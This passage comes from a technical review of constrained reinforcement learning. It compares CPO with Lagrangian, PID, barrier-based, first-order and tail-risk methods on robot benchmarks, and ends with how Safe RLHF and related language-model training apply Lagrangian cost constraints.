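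The tables in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* include CPO results for both kinds of task at a cost limit of 25. CPO finished below the limit on all six velocity tasks, with costs from 0.2 to 21.9, and above it on all eight navigation tasks, with costs from 28.8 to 48.9. TRPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit on six of those eight, though usually by less. Its average cost on them was 28.7, compared with 40.1 for CPO and 182 for TRPO.

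The ranking on navigation tasks is therefore the same as in 2019, but CPO exceeds the cost limit by less. Applying Ray and colleagues' violation formula to OmniSafe's average costs gives about 0.16 for CPO and 0.03 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The 0.16 is less than half of CPO's 2019 figure for Point and Car, although the task selection differs and averaging the costs before applying the formula lowers the result somewhat. CPO also gave up most of the reward on the four button tasks, earning between 0.2 and 5.1 where TRPO earned between 20.5 and 30.6, and still exceeded the limit.

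The difference between the velocity and navigation results fits the explanation that results depend on the task. A running robot can sense its own speed at every step, whereas a navigating robot has to recognise and steer around obstacles in a new layout each time. But if the published runs used the OmniSafe code with the sign error and mixed units described earlier, they are weak evidence about CPO.

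OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the costs of all training episodes over five seeds on four tasks. Both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned high reward, but their costs fluctuated widely, and PPO-Lagrangian's fluctuated more. This partly agrees with the 2017 finding. However, the plots omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could include the worst violations.

Careful tuning can make CPO competitive. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to choose each algorithm's settings, then trained robots that repeatedly lost and regained legs. On a two-legged running robot with a speed limit, CPO's total cost per task averaged 496, compared with 831 for PPO-Lagrangian and 577 for a Lagrangian method with a more elaborate multiplier update. The three earned similar rewards.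 On a four-legged robot, CPO's cost fell between those of the other two methods.

In the same study, a robot arm worked around a coffee mug, with a cost for tipping it. CPO completed 85 per cent of its tasks and PPO-Lagrangian 12 per cent, but CPO's average total cost was about a quarter higher. Costs varied so much between runs that this difference in cost may be due to chance. In Safety Gym, too, CPO kept more of its task performance but had higher costs than the Lagrangian method. Coursey and colleagues did not run Safety Gym's navigation tasks, so their results do not show whether better tuning would have changed the 2019 ranking.

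CPO was still a standard baseline in 2026. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and *CSPO* (2026) used it on nine. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) included CPO as a baseline, along with variants of it that add image-based scores to the reward. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (November 2026) compared CPO with a new method on four goal tasks, measuring return and how often episodes violated the constraint.

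Newer comparisons have not reversed the 2019 results. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that CPO earned relatively high returns on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but that its costs stayed close to or above the limit during training. In *CRAX* (2026), a faster benchmark with ten seeds per result, PPO-Lagrangian was the only baseline to meet every cost limit on the two harder levels.

Researchers proposing a new method have little reason to tune CPO as carefully as their own algorithm. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* took the settings for its baselines from the papers that introduced them or had tested them on the same environments. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but a comparison that tuned every method equally would better show how well CPO can do on a new task.

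## Diagnosing failures and choosing another method

When CPO fails on a task, the cost and reward curves usually show how. Cost may swing around the limit, or the policy may become safe but do nothing useful. Updates may be too slow, and a run can look fine on average while a few episodes go badly wrong. Researchers have proposed remedies for each failure, but most reduce reward or weaken guarantees.

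### Cost swings around the limit

Noisy cost estimates are one cause of constraint violations. Suppose episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, and CPO averages 30 episodes per update. The average then has a standard error of about 5.5, so a policy with a true cost of 30 will appear to be under a limit of 25 nearly one time in five. When that happens, CPO will optimize for reward when it should be reducing cost.

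CPO also ignores the limit until the policy is close to it. In the earlier worked example, where the limit was 25, a policy with a cost of 24 took the plain TRPO step, to a predicted cost of 24.8. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) blame these two features for CPO's tendency to oscillate and overshoot.

Their algorithm, C-TRPO, changes the shape of the trust region. It adds a barrier term to the KL divergence, which grows as a step uses up the margin m between the current cost and the limit. In the logarithmic version, a step with a predicted cost increase of a adds this amount:

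β · (−log(1 − a/m) − a/m)

The term goes to infinity as a approaches m, so the trust region excludes every policy with a predicted cost above the limit. The setting β controls the barrier's strength, and the update approaches CPO's as β approaches zero.

With the worked example's numbers and β = 1, C-TRPO would go from a cost of 24 to a predicted 24.05 instead of 24.8, and would keep 62 per cent of the predicted gain in reward. Starting from a cost of 15, it would keep 93 per cent, because the barrier is weak when the margin is large. The algorithm recalculates the margin at every update, so the barrier slows the approach to the limit without changing which policy is best, whereas a fixed penalty for being near the limit would change which policy is best.

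If the policy still exceeds the cost limit, C-TRPO takes recovery steps, as CPO does. In the experiments, C-TRPO continued these steps until cost fell below 80 per cent of the limit, which keeps the policy from staying right at the limit.

Starting from a safe policy, an exact version of this update would never violate the limit. But it would need the true cost of each candidate policy, which the algorithm can only estimate. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that estimation errors can put the policy outside the safe set.

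C-TRPO was compared with nine other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four involving navigation and four with speed limits, using five seeds and 10 million steps per run. Its reward was competitive with the best. Its final policies met the cost limit on the combined measure, while CPO's did not, and it had less cost regret than the other high-reward methods. Removing either the barrier or the longer recovery made violations worse.

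*CSPO* reports a later, less favourable comparison of C-TRPO and CPO on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. C-TRPO's final cost exceeded the limit on three tasks (28.3, 28.9 and 34.8) and was higher than CPO's on all three. The experiments used OmniSafe, so the CPO results may reflect the coding errors described earlier. Even so, C-TRPO's own costs show that the barrier does not reliably keep a navigating robot within its limit.

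### Oscillation in Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods also oscillate, but for a different reason. The multiplier grows while cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as cost returns to the limit and then pushes cost lower than necessary. While cost is below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and cost rises again.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. A controller that responds only to accumulated error, called integral control, tends to oscillate. They added the two other terms of a standard PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller:

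ν = max(0, K_I · total past excess + K_P · current excess + K_D · latest rise in cost)

The three K values are settings. In the earlier example, a cost of 65 against a limit of 25 raised ν by 0.4. With K_P = 0.05, the proportional term would immediately add another 2, then disappear once cost returned to 25. The derivative term responds to a rise in cost before the excess has built up, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability.

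In a Safety Gym task where the four-legged Doggo robot presses buttons, the ordinary method's cost oscillated throughout training, while PID control reduced the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit. Two of the paper's three authors, Achiam and Abbeel, had also co-written the CPO paper. By 2020 they were improving the rival approach, partly because it was simpler and had matched or outperformed CPO in Safety Gym.

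PID control has not solved the problem on every task. In the *CSPO* comparison, it earned more reward than the ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO on all five speed-limit tasks but much less on the four navigation tasks. When the Point robot had to reach goals, for example, PID control earned a reward of 6.4 at a cost of 25.1, while ordinary PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 at a cost of 22.0. The extra settings may need tuning for each kind of task.

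The CSPO algorithm keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary boost while cost is above the limit. The boost is larger when cost responds weakly to changes in the policy and smaller when a strong correction would overshoot. Its final cost was below 25 on all nine tasks. CSPO is a promising alternative to PID control, but this evidence comes from its designers.

### Training stalls at safe but useless behaviour

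CPO appeared too permissive in Safety Gym, but it can be far too cautious when the cost limit is zero. The same update rule explains both results. In the worked example, CPO takes a recovery step whenever cost is more than 1 above the limit. With a limit of 25, recovery starts only when cost exceeds 26, and many updates try to increase reward near a boundary that CPO estimates poorly. If the limit is zero, any policy with a cost above 1 triggers a recovery step, which doesn't take reward into account.

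The policy may reach zero cost by barely attempting the task. To learn anything useful from there, it would usually have to incur some cost for a while, which CPO's constraint rules out. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, found that CPO's updates on such tasks were mostly at right angles to the direction of higher reward, or pointed away from it. They took this as a sign that CPO was spending much of its time in recovery.

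SB-TRPO has no separate recovery phase. At each update, it calculates the largest reduction in cost that the trust region allows and requires only a fraction of it, normally 75 per cent. It uses the rest of the step to increase reward. Requiring 100 per cent would make the algorithm the same as CPO with a cost limit of zero.

In the worked example, the recovery step reduces predicted cost by 1 and reward by 0.80. The best step that reduces cost by 0.75 would reduce reward by only 0.20. SB-TRPO would reduce reward by 0.55 because it blends the pure reward step with the pure cost step instead of solving for the best step. Kanwar and colleagues chose the blend because the exact calculation is often numerically fragile.

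They trained both algorithms with a cost limit of zero for 20 million steps on the hardest versions of several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds. The table shows three of the results. A negative reward on the first two tasks means that the robot, on balance, moved away from its target.

| Task | CPO: episodes without a violation | CPO: reward | SB-TRPO: episodes without a violation | SB-TRPO: reward |
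|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 86% | −1.5 | 68% | 2.4 |
| Point Button | 76% | −3.2 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 880 | 100% | 860 |

CPO did as well as SB-TRPO on Hopper Velocity, a speed-limit task for a one-legged robot, so a zero cost limit does not always make CPO stall. A hopping robot can slow down and still make progress, but a robot in a crowded arena risks hitting something whenever it moves.

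On Point Goal, SB-TRPO learned the task but violated the limit in about a third of episodes. If a single violation is unacceptable, neither policy is usable. SB-TRPO is more useful when the designer wants as few violations as possible and would otherwise get a robot that does nothing. It does not apply directly to cost limits above zero.

The GUARD experiments described earlier also used a zero limit, but CPO kept its reward near TRPO's and had trouble meeting the limit. A recovery step reduces cost only if the estimated cost gradient is accurate, and that estimate may have been poor for GUARD's more complex robots. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a zero limit alone is not enough to predict how CPO will fail.

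### Updates are slow or fragile

CPO's matrix calculations and line search take time. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) also lists three sources of error in CPO's updates: limited samples, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate gradient method. The paper's algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids the last two.

FOCOPS first asks what the best update would be if the policy could assign any probability to any action, without the restrictions of a neural network. The answer has a simple form:

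π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp((A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a))/λ)

Suppose a robot chooses a fast and a slow route equally often. The fast route has a reward advantage of 0.3 and a cost advantage of 0.6, and the slow route has −0.3 and −0.6. With λ = 1.5, the ideal policy takes the fast route 60 per cent of the time when ν = 0 and 40 per cent when ν = 1. FOCOPS then trains the network towards this ideal policy by ordinary gradient descent. It ignores states where the network has already changed too much, and stops early if the average change exceeds δ.

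This simplicity weakens the link to the theory. CPO's worst-case bound applies to the ideal policy, but not to the network that approximates it. FOCOPS also keeps λ fixed and adjusts ν by the usual Lagrangian rule, because solving for both exactly would be impractical. It therefore cannot recompute the multiplier from scratch at each update, as CPO does.

Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with CPO on six robots with speed limits, using ten seeds. FOCOPS earned more reward on all six, including 2,486 against CPO's 1,040 on the two-legged Walker. CPO finished below the limit every time, while FOCOPS exceeded it on two robots, by at most about 3 per cent. On two versions of Circle, the task from the original CPO paper, both methods kept cost at about the limit of 50, and FOCOPS earned roughly twice as much reward.

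The result again reverses on navigation tasks. In the *CSPO* comparison, FOCOPS had a higher cost and a lower reward than CPO on goal-reaching tasks with both Point and Car. Its costs were about 31, above the limit of 25. FOCOPS is a reasonable first choice for tasks with speed limits, but its results on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

### A good average hides bad episodes

CPO limits the average cost per episode. If each step in a hazard has a cost of 1, a robot that spends 25 steps in hazards in every 1,000-step episode meets a limit of 25. So does one that spends all 1,000 steps in hazards in 2.5 per cent of episodes and none in the others. Improving CPO's estimates would not rule out the second policy, because both policies meet the limit. A limit of zero would rule out both, since these costs are never negative, but training may then stall.

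A designer can instead limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold ℓ. The obvious way is to give each episode above the threshold a cost of 1 and all others 0, then run CPO as usual. But if the permitted probability is 2 per cent and each batch has 30 episodes, a policy exactly at the limit will produce no violations in more than half of its batches, so those batches will contain no examples of what to avoid.

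Tangri and Calliess use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of episode cost, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality then bounds the chance of a high cost, whatever the distribution, as long as μ is below ℓ:

P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

For a limit of 2 per cent, the mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. With ℓ = 100, the steady robot passes because its standard deviation is zero. The erratic one has a standard deviation of about 156, so it fails by a wide margin.

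To use this in a CPO-style update, the algorithm has to turn the variance into costs for individual steps. If the total cost so far is y and the next step adds a cost of c, the square of the total cost increases by c² + 2yc. The algorithm treats this increase as a second cost and adds y to the state so that its networks can predict the increase. The rest works much as in CPO.

Tangri and Calliess tested the method, which they call Canary, on three tasks with 30 seeds and a limit of 2 per cent. The table shows their version of the Point Goal task with a threshold of 100. CPO used the 0-or-1 cost, and CVaR-CPO limited the average cost of the worst 2 per cent of episodes. All figures come from the second half of training.

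| Method | Episodes above the threshold | Runs that met the 2% limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |

Canary was the most reliable method over the three tasks, although CVaR-CPO equalled it here and earned more reward. Canary is cautious mainly because the inequality it uses has to hold even for very unusual cost distributions. On a task with a limited battery, only 0.2 per cent of its episodes exceeded the threshold, when the limit allowed 2 per cent, and it earned a reward of 81, compared with 203 for CPO. Canary also needs costs to occur often enough to estimate their variance. And because it limits only the probability of exceeding the threshold, it does not restrict how high costs can be in the 2 per cent of episodes that are allowed to exceed it.

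### What language-model training adopted

Language models raise a similar problem, because the most helpful answer to a request may be harmful. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses and then scores the language model's output. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

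Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The average is a weaker safeguard here than in robot navigation because costs can be negative. Three very safe responses at −2 each can cancel out a harmful one at +6. They included an adjustable offset to make the limit stricter.

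*Safe RLHF* (2023) used a Lagrangian method rather than CPO's update. *BeaverTails* (2023), a related paper on the training data, identifies it as PPO-Lagrangian, one of the methods that ranked above CPO in Safety Gym. Human evaluators judged Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. The adaptive multiplier also balanced these two aims better than fixed weights did.

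Later work has mostly kept the multiplier and changed other parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images as input. To save memory and computation, *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the Lagrangian approach to direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference data without the usual reinforcement learning stage. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still poses the problem in Lagrangian form and includes a test on a model with only 70 million parameters.

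*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a multiplier to GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO divides the scores by their spread, which can cancel the multiplier's effect. If cost dominates the combined score, doubling the multiplier doubles the spread, and the division removes the change. Standardising reward and cost separately before combining them fixes this. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for robots controlled by vision-language models.

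A multiplier is convenient even when the model isn't retrained. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that, for a fixed multiplier, the best policy is the original model with its probabilities shifted towards responses with high reward and low cost, so the multiplier is the only number left to find.

Two other approaches avoid an adaptive multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) uses closed-form updates to maximise one objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. None of these methods uses CPO's update.

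One likely reason is that CPO's matrix calculations and line search require a lot of computation for a model with billions of parameters. The other is that CPO's main advantage matters less here. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, distinguish tasks that must be safe throughout training from those where only the final policy must be safe, and put alignment fine-tuning in the second group. Harmful answers produced during training normally don't reach users. This reasoning is weaker for a model that acts on real systems while it trains.

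### Matching a method to the problem

| Situation | Method to try | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| CPO's cost swings around a positive limit | C-TRPO | Poor cost estimates can still take it over the limit |
| A Lagrangian method's cost swings | PID control of the multiplier | More settings to tune, and low reward on some navigation tasks |
| The limit is zero and the policy does nothing useful | SB-TRPO | More violations than CPO on some tasks |
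| CPO's updates are too slow, and the limit is on speed | FOCOPS | No worst-case bound for the trained network |
| Rare, very costly episodes matter more than the average | Canary or CVaR-CPO | Much lower reward |
| Only the final policy has to be safe, as in most language-model training | A Lagrangian method | Violations during training |
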